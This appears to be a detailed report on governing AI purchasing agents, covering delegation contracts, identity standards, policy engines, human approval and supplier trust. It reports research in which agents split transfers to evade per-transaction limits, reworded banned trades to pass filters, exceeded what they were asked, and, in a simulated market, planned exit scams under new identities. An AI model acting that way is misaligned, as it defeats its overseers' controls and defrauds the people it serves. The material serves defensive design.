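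Readers who commented on NIST's post noticed the same gap. One observed that an agent can drift from what its principal intended even when every identity and authorisation is valid. Another wrote that permissions control what an agent can reach, but not what it does with that access. More permission fields would catch some of these errors, but to rule out every wrong purchase, the librarian would in effect have to choose the chairs.

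A delegation contract keeps the purpose attached to the authority. It is a record, readable by software, of the terms on which one party hands a task to another. Beheshti and colleagues list terms of delegation among the things MCP lacks, so the city would have to write its own format for now. For the chairs, the contract might contain:

| Term | Content | How the city can check it |
|---|---|---|
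| Purpose | Seating for children aged 4 to 8 in the reading room | A person, or a second model, compares it with the order |
| Requirements | Seat height of 30 to 35 cm, delivery by 30 November | Ordinary code, if the listing gives the height |
| Matters to refer back | Any recurring charge | Ordinary code for listed charges, a person for the small print |
| Further delegation | One more agent at most, run by the city | The authorisation server |
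| Evidence to return | The quotes considered and the reason for the choice | The harness rejects a result without them |
| Responsible person | The head of purchasing | The staff directory |

The token can carry a fingerprint of the contract instead of its full text. Each agent then works from the librarian's original terms rather than another agent's summary, and the finance system can refuse an order if the contract behind it has changed. Ordinary code can also use these terms in the rules it applies at each call.

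A contract gives the city something definite to compare the order with, before or after it pays, though it won't stop a model from misreading "seating for children". Writing one takes time, and few librarians would do it for a box of printer paper, so the office could use a standard contract for routine purchases and write detailed ones only for unusual or expensive purchases.

### NIST's project and the work at the IETF

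NIST began asking for views on agent identity in February 2026, with the concept paper by Booth and colleagues. It proposes a demonstration project, leading to a practice guide with worked examples built in NIST's laboratories. The project would cover five areas:

- identifying agents
- authorising them
- linking them to the people who delegate to them
- logging what they do
- tracking where their data came from

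The paper asks how to give an agent the least authority it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will need, how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action, and how it might convey the intent behind that action. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

The project's first phase covers agents within an enterprise and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. The city could therefore use the guide for its own agent and finance system. The guide would help less with the marketplace, where the city doesn't control the sellers' agents.

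The August post reviews five habits that weaken agent identity: sharing credentials, using long-lived keys, granting broad access, running agents under a user's local account, and asking a person to approve too much. NIST warns that constant approval requests can cause consent fatigue, in which people start to click "allow" without reading. If the agent's permissions are also vague, it may end up with more freedom than its designers intended.

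In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in the series, followed on 27 October and moves from bad habits to design principles. None of these documents creates a new protocol.

New protocols are more the IETF's responsibility. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme at the IETF's 127th meeting, in San Francisco. Three groups took up parts of the problem, including the OAuth working group, which deals with authorisation, and Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE), which deals with identities for running programs. In a joint session, these two groups examined OAuth's client identifiers and the difference between naming a piece of software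 and naming one running copy of it.

The third group, Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT), comes closest to addressing the chain problem. It met as a "birds of a feather" session, which the IETF uses to explore whether a topic needs a working group, so a finished standard for tracing delegation through several agents is some way off. Proposals for parts of the problem are further along. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification for passing the details of an authorisation through a series of calls so that each delegation can narrow the authority granted.

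### Whether existing standards are enough

NIST regards today's identity standards as the foundation for future ones, and the Coalition for Secure AI advises organisations to extend their existing identity systems rather than replace them. There is a good case for this approach. Short-lived tokens would have limited the damage from a leaked key, and a separate identity would have kept the insurers' agents' activity out of the adjusters' logs. The organisations in both cases had these remedies available and didn't use them, so another standard might not have helped.

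The OpenID Foundation agrees about the remedies but thinks they are inadequate for longer chains of agents. In its example, a person's request goes through a personal agent and a specialist agent to an outside company's agent. The last service may receive only the final agent's identity, with no record of the person or the agents in between. The foundation argues that existing token formats do not represent this history cleanly.

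The token exchange standard partly answers this, because a token can list earlier actors inside the entry for the current one. But under the standard, the receiving service must not use those earlier entries to decide on access. The list also leaves out what each actor was allowed to do, and the receiving service has to rely on the server that issued the token for the list's accuracy. That is acceptable when the city owns the server, but when three companies are involved, the finance system would have to trust another company's record of the whole chain.

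Services also need a way to decide which parties to trust in the first place. The OpenID Foundation finds that companies often rely on manually maintained lists of approved partners and manually exchanged keys. It recommends a layer beneath OAuth in which recognised authorities sign statements about who runs each service and which keys are current, and services refuse any request whose chain of signatures fails verification. Its example is its own standard, OpenID Federation, so the foundation has an interest in the recommendation, but the gap it describes is real. One commenter on NIST's post goes further and wants a new architecture in which software can verify each link between agents, people and organisations, though the commenter works for a company developing one.

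Neither side offers a test showing that one design prevents misuse that the other allows. From the arguments alone, existing standards seem sufficient within one organisation but incomplete across several. The city can avoid most of the unsolved problems by never delegating spending power outside its own systems. A request for a quote gives no authority to the selling agent, which acts for its supplier throughout. The buying agent and the selling agent need only prove to each other whom they represent, and the marketplace can confirm this for both.

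### The privacy objection

Some officials want identification to go much further. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a senior intelligence official, called for these IDs and said the government still lacks a unified system for identifying agents across its agencies. There seems to be little reason to object to such IDs within a government network.

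Flanagan is more worried about agents that act for private individuals. A record of websites visited already reveals a lot about a person, but an agent's requests can also reveal what they wanted, what constraints they had, and which decisions they were willing to hand over. In Flanagan's example, someone asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a set price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No single company needs all of this information, but if each receives the same identifier for the agent or its user, the companies can combine what they have.

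Flanagan doubts that every service needs to identify the agent. A service may want to assign liability, block abuse, offer a format that suits software or protect its advertising income, and each purpose requires different information. A service can also verify that an agent is authorized to do something without learning who authorized it. A hotel, for instance, needs to know that someone will pay for the room, and a payment provider can guarantee this without sharing the guest's medical history.

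Liability is the hardest purpose of identification to reconcile with privacy, because somebody must be able to find the responsible person after a loss. One compromise is to give each service a different pseudonym for the same user, and let the issuer of the pseudonyms reveal the user's name only in a dispute. Services then can't match their records by identifier, though a distinctive request may still identify the user. The issuer also becomes an attractive target for attackers, and a reputation earned under one pseudonym doesn't carry over to another.

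The objection is weaker for the city, a public body that has to account for its purchases, but it still applies to the librarian. Suppliers need to know that the purchasing office is responsible for the order, so the tokens and messages the city sends out can name the office, while the city keeps the librarian's name in its own records.

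## Writing and enforcing shared policies

The token for the librarian's chairs limits one order to 4,400 euros. The purchasing office has other rules that the token doesn't include, such as which charges need a person's consent. Software can apply such a rule only after someone has turned it into a test with a definite answer.

### From a written rule to a checked one

Suppose the office's handbook states the limits on the buying agent's orders and tells it to ask about recurring charges. To make this checkable, the city's staff identify the subject (who is acting), the action, the resource it affects and the conditions. A readable version might look like this:

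```
policy:   purchasing-limits, version 7
subject:  any program acting for the purchasing office
action:   create an order
resource: the purchasing office's budget

refuse if the supplier is not on the approved list
refuse if the total before tax is over 5,000 euros
refuse if this month's orders plus this one exceed 40,000 euros
ask if    the order includes a recurring charge
allow if  none of the above applies
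```

A program called a policy engine compares each request with the rule, and a refusal takes priority over a question. If the office has already spent 31,000 euros this month, three requests would go as follows:

| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 40 chairs at 110 euros from an approved supplier | Allowed | The order costs 4,400 euros and brings the month to 35,400 |
| 40 chairs at 98 euros from a supplier the city has not approved | Refused | The supplier is not on the list |
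| A printer for 1,200 euros from an approved supplier, with a service plan at 35 euros a month | Sent to a person | The plan is a recurring charge |

The engine rejects the cheaper chairs because it can't weigh the 480-euro saving against the rule. Staff who want those chairs have to approve the supplier first.

Writing the rule this precisely also exposes gaps in the handbook, which doesn't mention tax. If the limit included tax, the engine would refuse the allowed order, which would cost 5,280 euros with 20 percent tax.

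Engineers usually write such rules in a policy language. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) mentions two common systems, Open Policy Agent and Amazon's Cedar, whose decisions depend mainly on who is asking and what they want to use. The paper instead uses Datalog, an older database language, because rules for agents often depend on what has already happened. *Governance-as-a-Service* (Gaurav, Heikkonen and Chaudhary, 2025) uses a simpler format in which each rule has an identifier, a pattern to match, a type and a severity. Any of these could express the purchasing limits.

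A language model can draft the rules from the handbook, but it may leave out a clause or invent one. Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every requirement in the text has at least one rule and that every rule has a basis in the text. *NOMOS* (2026) describes several systems that test or verify the translated rules before use, and another that leaves the final decision to a model. For a spending limit, using tested or verified rules is clearly better because the same order always gets the same answer.

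### Testing and versioning

Testing starts with a list of requests and the decision each should get. The list should include amounts on either side of each limit, such as 5,000.00 and 5,000.01 euros. *AgentWall* (2026), which presents a safety layer for agents on a personal computer, includes a list of requests and expected decisions. In one test, the software should have asked a person before deleting a temporary folder, but it refused outright.

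Testing a policy only on forbidden requests would not show whether it also blocks permitted ones, and a policy that refused everything would pass. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) therefore pairs each forbidden use with a permitted one and keeps the rest of the situation the same. For example, a city could submit the same order for chairs twice, once with the supplier on the approved list and once with the supplier off it.

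In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) advise running a new policy in flag-only mode first, so that the engine logs its decisions without acting on them. They also want the log to record which version of the policy was in force at each step, so that if the city lowers its limit in March, an auditor can still judge a February order by the old limit. All three authors work for a company that makes a policy engine, and their paper reports no experiments, but both recommendations are ordinary good practice for software.

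Flag-only runs can also reveal rules that cause trouble together. In the design Kaptein and colleagues propose, each rule returns a probability *p* that an action violates it, and the engine works out the chance of at least one violation:

v = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If 20 rules each return 5 percent for the same order, the combined score is about 64 percent, which could block an order that no single rule would block alone. The scores in their product are not yet calibrated against real violation rates, which is another reason for the purchasing limits to return yes or no.

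### Where to put the check

The purchasing policy applies to any program acting for the office. The city might also run an ordinary service that reorders printer paper when stocks are low. That service would send the finance system the same kind of request as the buying agent does, and the engine can check both the same way because the rule doesn't depend on whether a model chose the order. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) recommends keeping policies outside any one model or agent framework, which would also let the city change vendors without rewriting its rules.

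When the engine refuses a request, the paper-ordering service reports an error and stops, while the agent may look for another way to do the task. The engine should therefore give it a specific reason, such as "supplier not approved", so that the agent tries another supplier rather than another route to the same one.

A policy enforcement point is the part of a system that allows an action, refuses it, or sends it for approval. It can be in the harness, in the receiving service, or in a gateway, which is a program that calls from many agents pass through to reach tools and services.

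| Place | What it can see | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The librarian's request and the agent's earlier steps | Other agents, and calls that the agent makes through code it has written |
| Gateway | Calls from many agents to many services | Calls that take another route, and the reasons for a call |
| Receiving service | Its own records and every request it receives | What the agent did elsewhere |

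*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) finds that industry products, including Cisco's gateway for MCP traffic, increasingly enforce policy where an action takes place rather than in the model's instructions. There is less agreement on which enforcement point works best. In *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), a system that monitors traffic among five shopping agents prevented 98.3 percent of violations in artificial attacks, compared with 78.8 percent for checks at each agent's own boundary. This suggests that some violations can be detected only by monitoring several agents together.

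Hard limits on money still belong in the finance system. The harness is better for rules about the order of the agent's steps, and a gateway becomes worthwhile once the city runs several agents. If a vendor hosts an agent and shares only its logs, the city can detect violations afterwards but can't prevent them, unless the agent has to go through the city's own systems.

### What the experiments found

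Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 measured what runtime checks achieve:

- *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 with no policy, with the policy in its prompt, and with a second model trained to check each call.
- Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote four rules in ordinary code to check an agent that handled airline customers' requests. The agent used GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model.
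- Palumbo and colleagues tested their Datalog rules on several sets of tasks. One was AgentDojo, which hides prompt injections in material that an agent reads during office work.
- Gaurav and colleagues checked the trades proposed by simulated trading agents.
- *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) used a small trained model to check a web-browsing agent.

| Experiment | Effect on violations | Effect on legitimate work |
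|---|---|---|
| *AgentPolicyForge* | Forbidden calls went through in 98.5% of test episodes with no policy, 14.8% with the policy in the prompt and 8.2% with the trained checker | With the policy in the prompt, the agent rejected 8.8% of legitimate requests |
| Reddy and colleagues | The code blocked forbidden changes that its rules covered | Successful runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0% |
| Palumbo and colleagues, AgentDojo | Successful attacks fell from 14.1% to 0.9% | Completed tasks fell from 83.7% to 62.5% |
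| Palumbo and colleagues, drug-safety research | Unauthorised database queries fell from 40 to 0 over 15 runs | All 15 answers were correct with and without the rules |
| Gaurav and colleagues | The engine blocked 33 of 42 trades | In a separate comparison, 5% of its blocks were mistaken |
| *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* | The checker blocked 72% of forbidden actions | Tasks completed within policy rose from 10.2% to 16.3% |

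Stating the policy in the prompt helps, but an agent that still broke it in one of seven test episodes would be too unreliable to trust with a budget. The episodes were designed to provoke violations, so the rate in ordinary work should be lower.

Checks raised the success rate for the airline agent and lowered it on AgentDojo, probably because the tasks differ. The airline's tools accepted any well-formed request, so an agent could cancel a non-refundable ticket and report success. Errors like this, which no tool flagged, accounted for 78 percent of the failures that Reddy and colleagues observed. Blocking the cancellation gave the agent a chance to handle the request correctly. Many AgentDojo tasks require an agent to act on text from outside, and a strict rule blocks some of these legitimate actions along with the attacks.

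Reddy and colleagues found no benefit in a retail test where the tools already enforced the shop's rules. This supports putting the city's spending limits in the finance system. A second copy in the harness would add little and could contain its own errors.

Reddy and colleagues audited five candidate rules and found that the rate of false refusals varied greatly between them. All 161 of the cancellation rule's refusals were correct, but 40 of the baggage rule's 42 were false. Overall, about a fifth of refusals were false (63 of 320). The team tested the rules on the same tasks it used to write them, so the rules might make more errors on new tasks. A city should therefore track false refusals for each rule rather than rely on one average.

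Rules that match words are also easier to evade than rules that compare numbers. Gaurav and colleagues found that 35 percent of requests that reworded a banned action got past their engine, for example by asking for a "short exposure" instead of a short sale. Revised rules cut this to 15 percent, but the team tested them on the same attacks, so requests with new wording would probably get through more often.

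The checks themselves add little delay. *AgentSpec* (2025) measured 1 to 3 milliseconds to evaluate its rules, in runs that lasted about 10 to 25 seconds. The trained checker for the web agent took 27 milliseconds per call. Retries add more time. In the drug-safety test, agents that had skipped an approval step had to go back for it, and the average run went from 59 to 67 seconds.

### Refusing by default or keeping work moving

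Eventually an agent will propose an action that no rule covers. If the policy engine refuses such actions by default, staff have to write a rule for every legitimate action, and work stops until they do. If it allows them by default, a new kind of misuse will succeed the first time someone tries it. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a checker that refuses any call whose effect it can't model, such as a general command to the operating system. In one set of tests, these calls made up 13 percent of everything it stopped.

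Designers also have to choose what happens when the engine itself fails. Kaptein and colleagues want it to fail closed, blocking all actions, wherever regulators expect guarantees. Reddy and colleagues let a call through if their checking code crashed, so that a programming error would not block good requests. That was reasonable in a benchmark, but if a real engine did the same, an attacker could bypass the rules by crashing or overloading it.

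The city can make this choice separately for each action. Suppose it places 200 orders a month and the engine is unavailable for 1 percent of working time. Failing closed would delay about two orders a month, which a clerk could place by hand. A price lookup spends no money, so it can go ahead without the engine if the tool has passed vetting and the request contains no private data.

### When several organisations' policies apply

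An order on the marketplace has to satisfy the city's policy, the marketplace's terms and the supplier's conditions. Each participant can check the request against its own rules, so they don't have to merge the rules into one document. The order goes ahead only if all three allow it. If the marketplace permits binding orders up to 20,000 euros and the city permits them up to 5,000, the lower limit applies without negotiation.

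Policy engines often use a rule called deny-overrides, under which one refusal outweighs any number of permissions. Gaurav and colleagues use a longer ranking, in which blocking takes priority, followed by escalation to a person, a warning, and permission.

Ranking doesn't help when one policy requires an action that another forbids. Suppose the marketplace requires buyers to confirm a reserved offer within four hours, and the offer includes a service plan that needs a clerk's approval. If the offer arrives on Friday evening, the agent must break one of the rules. Doing nothing would break the marketplace's rule, so the city should agree with the marketplace beforehand that an offer lapses without penalty if nobody approves it in time.

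*SARC* (2026) argues that people must settle such conflicts, either in advance or when they arise, and that agents must never negotiate them in conversation, because nobody could audit the result. The same applies when an action has several principals. If the library and the purchasing office share the cost of a printer, the policy should state whether both must consent or whether one is enough.

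*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) reviews other methods, such as voting, asking a language model to decide, and applying whichever policy most resembles the request. It finds that choosing a policy by resemblance adds randomness to a decision that should be predictable. None of the methods it reviews offers formal guarantees when different kinds of policy conflict, such as a flexible rule about content and a strict rule about access. *SARC* only sketches how its approach would work in a market with outside agents, and Kaptein and colleagues leave policies that span organisations to future research. Having each participant run its own checks is therefore a cautious choice, but it is still unknown how well this would work in a real marketplace.

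### Five levels of autonomy

Beheshti and colleagues define five levels of autonomy and the minimum controls for each. The examples here come from the purchasing office:

| Level | Example | Required controls |
|---|---|---|
| L0: advisory only | The agent suggests suppliers | A record of its sources, and an explanation |
| L1: tool recommendation | The agent proposes an order for a clerk to approve | Human approval |
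| L2: bounded execution | The agent places an order that the clerk has specified | A delegation contract and a harness |
| L3: multi-step orchestration | The agent collects quotes, chooses one and orders | Continuous monitoring and a way to withdraw its authority |
| L4: high-consequence autonomy | The agent negotiates a building contract | Certification, audit and a liability model |

The city's buying agent is already at L3, so in addition to a spending limit in the harness, it needs somebody who watches what it does and can stop it. It makes sense for each level to keep the controls of the levels below, since an agent that runs a whole purchase still needs a delegation contract.

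The scale combines how freely an agent acts with how much harm it could do, but the two don't always increase together. An agent might take 50 steps to compare prices with very little risk, while a single step could change a supplier's bank details. The city should therefore assign levels to tasks rather than to agents. The scale also requires human approval only at L1, although the printer's service plan shows that an L3 agent needs it for some decisions.

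### When a person has to approve

Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions helps only if that person checks them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity both identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 cases users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do.

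There is some evidence that reviewers become less strict over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, and their approval rate for the agent Copilot rose by 9.1 percentage points. Reviewers who had handled several agents became more lenient towards all of them by similar amounts, which suggests that the reviewers changed, though the agents may also have improved.

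*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of a reviewer who tires to show that more requests for approval can make a system less safe. As a made-up example, suppose a clerk catches 90 percent of bad orders when ten orders a week need approval, but only 30 percent when 200 do. If the ten riskiest orders include 60 percent of the bad ones, reviewing only those ten catches 54 percent of all bad orders (0.6 × 0.9), while reviewing all 200 catches 30 percent. The study is a simulation, not a test on people, so a real office would have to find the right number of requests by trial and error.

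For the printer, the clerk's screen should show the total cost with the service plan, 2,460 euros over three years, and not just the 1,200 euros due now. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Amazon's agent platform lets a person either confirm an action or take over and change its details first. The second option would let the clerk remove the service plan and still buy the printer.

A clerk may be approving orders without checking them if each approval takes two seconds or if the clerk has not refused anything for months. The city can test its clerks by occasionally inserting a harmless fake order that they should reject.

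### Permitted actions that add up to a forbidden result

Most of the purchasing rule applies to one order at a time, which leaves it open to order splitting. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a chatbot without tools refused to transfer $2,000 because the limit was $1,000 per transaction. With a transfer tool, the agent made two transfers of $1,000.

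*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) calls this a cumulative violation, because a checker can recognise it only by relating an action to earlier ones. The simplest remedy is a cumulative limit. The city could add a line to its policy:

```
ask if    the same department's orders for the same kind of goods
          total over 5,000 euros in 30 days
```

If the agent splits a 9,800-euro furniture purchase into two orders of 4,900 euros, the second now goes to a person. The new line sends such orders to a person instead of refusing them because some will be legitimate, such as an order for 1,500 euros of chairs three weeks after one for 4,000 euros of shelves. An agent could still avoid this check by describing some of the furniture as library equipment, so the finance system should assign the category from the supplier's catalogue.

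Other violations depend on the order of steps. In *LEANGUARD*'s customer-service tests, the checker stopped 338 calls that would have changed a record without the customer's confirmation. Each might have been fine if the agent had asked first. Kaptein and colleagues therefore define a policy as a function of four inputs:

π(A, P, s, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

Here A is the agent, P is the sequence of steps it has taken, s is the action it proposes, and Σ is shared information about what other agents have done. The result is the probability of a violation. Ordinary access control usually uses only A and the type of s. The engine can keep a few facts up to date, such as whether a person has approved the task, instead of rereading the whole history each time.

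Agents seem to accept most rules about order. In *AgentLTL* (2026), agents warned about the sequence or number of their steps repeated the same call less than 1.1 percent of the time, though reaching the same result through a different call would not count as a repeat. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked.

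Information can add up in the same way. Suppose the city wants to keep its maximum price for chairs secret. In three separate messages, the buying agent tells a supplier that the reading room has a furniture budget of 9,000 euros, that the tables will cost 4,200 euros, and that it needs 40 chairs. The supplier can now work out that the city could pay up to 120 euros a chair, although no single message contained that figure. *Deny Without Disabling* describes the general problem, in which every check passes but the pieces together reveal the protected information.

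One reply is to track where information came from. Palumbo and colleagues give this example of a rule in Datalog:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The policy engine refuses an action that sends something outside the organisation if both untrusted text and sensitive data influenced it. To check for these influences, the engine records which earlier messages could have affected each action. But a model may draw on anything in its context, so after an agent reads a confidential budget, the engine has to treat every later message from that agent as possibly containing information from the budget.

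On AgentDojo, a policy that blocked important actions after any contact with untrusted text reduced task completion from 83.7 to 33.2 percent. Another policy instead checked whether the user had asked for the action and where details such as the recipient had come from. Under that policy, completion was 62.5 percent, and 0.9 percent of attacks got through, compared with 0.6 percent under the stricter one. That seems a good trade for most office work, though an agent that handles medical records might justify the stricter policy.

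The purpose of a purchase is harder to check than the sequence of steps. If an employee buys an office chair to use at home, the supplier, price and sequence can all be correct. A second model could compare each order with the original request, but it can make mistakes, and injected text may mislead it. The city could let that model send orders to a person for review but never overrule a refusal by the policy engine.

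A person can also miss a cumulative violation if the screen shows only the latest action. A clerk who sees one order for 4,900 euros of furniture has little reason to object, so the screen should also show the earlier order and the combined total. Staff should regularly look for clusters of orders just below 5,000 euros, since an agent with a long memory could learn the limits.

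## Deciding how far to trust a component

Policies and approvals restrain the city's own agent, but they can't make a supplier's agent keep its promises. Suppose a selling agent proves that it belongs to Birk, an approved supplier, and that Birk has authorised it to sell furniture. After passing every identity check, it could still promise 40 chairs by Friday when the warehouse holds 12, and leave the library without chairs.

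Proposals for trustworthy agents often cover only identity and authority. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), for example, Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, proposes ways to confirm who runs an agent and what it may do, but not whether it meets its deadlines. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that an agent's identity also include evidence of its past behaviour. The remaining problem is deciding what counts as good evidence.

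### What a trust framework contains

A trust framework lets buyers share the work of judging a component. For selling agents, the marketplace might adopt these terms:

| Question | The marketplace's rule |
|---|---|
| Who may vouch? | Two testing firms that the marketplace has approved and no seller owns |
| On what evidence? | 200 test quotes, with proof of which software version gave them |
| For how long? | Six months, or until the model, tools or instructions change |
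| With what liability? | The tester pays up to 20,000 euros for a loss that a required test would have prevented |

Without the last rule, a tester that earns a fee for every agent it passes has little reason to fail any.

Someone also has to check the firms that do the testing. Under ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, accreditation bodies approve the firms that issue certificates. The audit firm Sensiba dates the first such approval by ANAB, an American accreditation body, to September 2024. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considers how to support good assurance firms.

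One framework can recognise another's certificates, so that a seller doesn't have to take every test twice. Suppose a school-supplies marketplace tests agents on only 50 quotes and lets its certificates run for two years. The city's marketplace could accept those certificates for orders up to 1,000 euros and treat them as expired after six months. It would also need prompt notice of withdrawn certificates, and an agreement that the other marketplace's testers will compensate the city's losses. If the school marketplace recognises a third framework, the city's marketplace shouldn't automatically do the same, because it hasn't examined that framework's tests.

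### Four kinds of evidence and how they age

A framework can draw on several kinds of evidence. Certification is an assessor's judgement that a component meets stated requirements. Technical attestation is signed proof of a technical fact. For example, a chip can sign a record of which software it is running. Service-level measurements record how well an agent has worked for a particular buyer, and reputation combines reports from many buyers.

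| Evidence | What it can prove | What happens after a model or tool update |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | One version met the requirements when the assessor looked | The certificate may remain valid although nobody has tested the new version |
| Technical attestation | A machine is running particular software | The old proof stops matching at once, but a new one doesn't show whether the agent still works well |
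| Service-level measurements | The agent's results on the buyer's own tasks | The buyer needs a new sample, which may take weeks |
| Reputation | What earlier customers reported | Old ratings can hide a change for months |

Certificates differ greatly in how long they last. UL's *Service Terms for AI Safety Certificate Services* (2026) make a certificate valid for three years. If a provider updates its model every two months, the certificate could remain valid through 17 updates. AIUC-1, a certification for agents, combines an annual audit with quarterly technical tests, so a new version might run for three months before its first test.

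Attestation is the best of the four kinds of evidence at detecting an update, if the provider runs its model on hardware that supports it. When a match fails, the marketplace could stop relying on the other evidence until somebody has tested the new version.

### Measuring an agent's service

Beheshti and colleagues list nine measures of agent service quality but describe validated metrics as future work. The last column below shows how far each measure has progressed.

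| Measure | Suggested test | Is there an accepted test? |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | Time from request to response | Yes |
| Availability | Share of time in operation | Yes |
| Cost | Tokens (fragments of text) or dollars per task | Yes |
| Factual reliability | Rate of invented statements, accuracy of citations | Only for particular sets of questions |
| Goal fidelity | Score for completing the goal | No, because each kind of task needs its own definition of success |
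| Policy compliance | Rate of broken rules | Only where software can check the rule |
| Uncertainty calibration | Expected calibration error | The formula is standard, but the way to obtain an agent's confidence isn't |
| Provenance completeness | Share of the path from goal to action that the logs cover | No |
| Effectiveness of human oversight | Share of harmful actions that reviewers stop | No, because somebody must first know which actions were harmful |

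Expected calibration error measures how far an agent's stated confidence is from its actual accuracy. Suppose a selling agent gives 100 delivery dates. It claims 90 percent confidence in 60 of them and gets 45 right, which is 75 percent. It claims 60 percent confidence in the other 40 and gets 24 right, exactly as claimed. The error is:

0.6 × |0.90 − 0.75| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.09

The city can use this figure to decide when to ask for a second quote, but only if the agent states its confidence the same way each time.

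To measure goal fidelity, the city could count an order as successful if the right goods arrive, in the right number, by the agreed date. As in sandbox tests, rare failures take many trials to show up. An agent that fails on 3 percent of orders has about a 5 percent chance of completing 100 orders without failing. The main reason to share results through a reputation system is that few buyers place 100 orders with one supplier between updates.

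### How a reputation score can mislead

A common way to turn reports into a score is the Beta reputation system, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed in 2002. In its simplest form:

score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

The score estimates the chance that the next deal will go well. The added 1 and 2 give a newcomer a score of 0.5 and stop a single good deal from producing a perfect score.

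Suppose a selling agent completes 98 orders of 50 euros each. Its score is 99/100 = 0.99. It then takes payment in advance for a 5,000-euro order and delivers nothing. Its score only falls to 99/101, or about 0.98, even though the loss exceeds the 4,900 euros of its earlier orders combined, because the formula counts deals without considering their value.

This makes it easy to build trust and then defect. The seller could also buy from itself to collect good reports faster. After defecting, it could keep the same identity for a while, because its score stays above a newcomer's 0.5 until it has more bad deals than good ones. After 99 defaults, it would do better to register again under a new identity.

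Honest sellers can benefit from the same weakness after an update. If an agent with 500 good orders gets a new model and fails 5 of its next 25, its score falls only from 0.998 to 0.989. Counting only the new version's orders gives 21/27, or 0.78, so a score should at least partly reset when the version changes.

Human sellers also behave worse when they have less future trade to lose. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of eBay in which negative feedback rose by 44 percent before sellers left. In the paper's own simulated market, GPT-4o ran every buyer and seller. When the researchers asked the sellers about their plans, every seller intended to exploit the final rounds. In 63 percent of answers, sellers intended to return under a new identity, and in 23 percent they planned to use small honest deals to prepare for a large dishonest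 one. GPT-4o is an old model, and the simulation's figures describe plans rather than completed frauds.

### Weighting by value, deposits and costly identities

The marketplace could count euros instead of orders. The defaulting agent's score would then fall to 4,901/9,902, or about 0.49, but only after the buyer had lost the money. Just before the default, the score would have been 0.9998. A separate score for each size of order would give an earlier warning. The agent had never completed an order over 1,000 euros, so its score for such orders would have been 0.5. But an honest supplier would also have to build a new score whenever it moved up to larger orders. Sellers could still fake sales, too. If the marketplace charges a 1 percent fee, a seller can buy 100,000 euros of goods from itself for 1,000 euros.

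Deposits change the seller's incentives before anyone loses money. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model a seller that can keep trading or take what its customers have entrusted to it and start again. In a simplified version, which leaves out the value of starting again, the seller gains by stealing when:

(θ − κ)V > (f − aκ)V / (1 − β)

V is the value of the orders it handles each month, θ is the share it can steal, κ is the deposit as a share of V, f is its profit margin, and a is the monthly cost of tying up the deposit. β is how much the seller values next month's income compared with this month's, so a seller that plans to leave soon has a low β.

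A seller that handles 5,000 euros a month, all paid in advance, at a 5 percent margin earns 250 euros a month. If its monthly discount factor β is 0.99, that future income is worth 25,000 euros to the seller today, and stealing 5,000 would be foolish. If β is 0.9, the income is worth only 2,500 euros, and stealing pays. Both the value of future income and the amount the seller could steal grow in proportion to sales, so a better reputation that brings in more sales gives a patient seller more reason to stay honest and an impatient one more reason to steal.

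Suppose the impatient seller has to post a deposit, and tying up the money costs 2 percent a month. Honesty becomes more profitable than cheating once the deposit exceeds 62.5 percent of monthly trade, or 3,125 euros. That deposit costs an honest seller 62.50 euros a month, a quarter of its profit. A large supplier could probably borrow more cheaply than a local joiner, so the same rule would cost the joiner more.

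Tying each account to a registered company is a better way to make new identities costly than charging a flat fee. Without a deposit, the impatient seller gains 2,500 euros by stealing, so the fee would have to be at least that high. To deter a seller ten times as large, it would have to be at least 25,000 euros, which no small newcomer would pay. With company registration, an honest supplier has to register only once, while a banned one needs a new company as well as a new account. The marketplace in the example can require this because it already checks who its sellers are.

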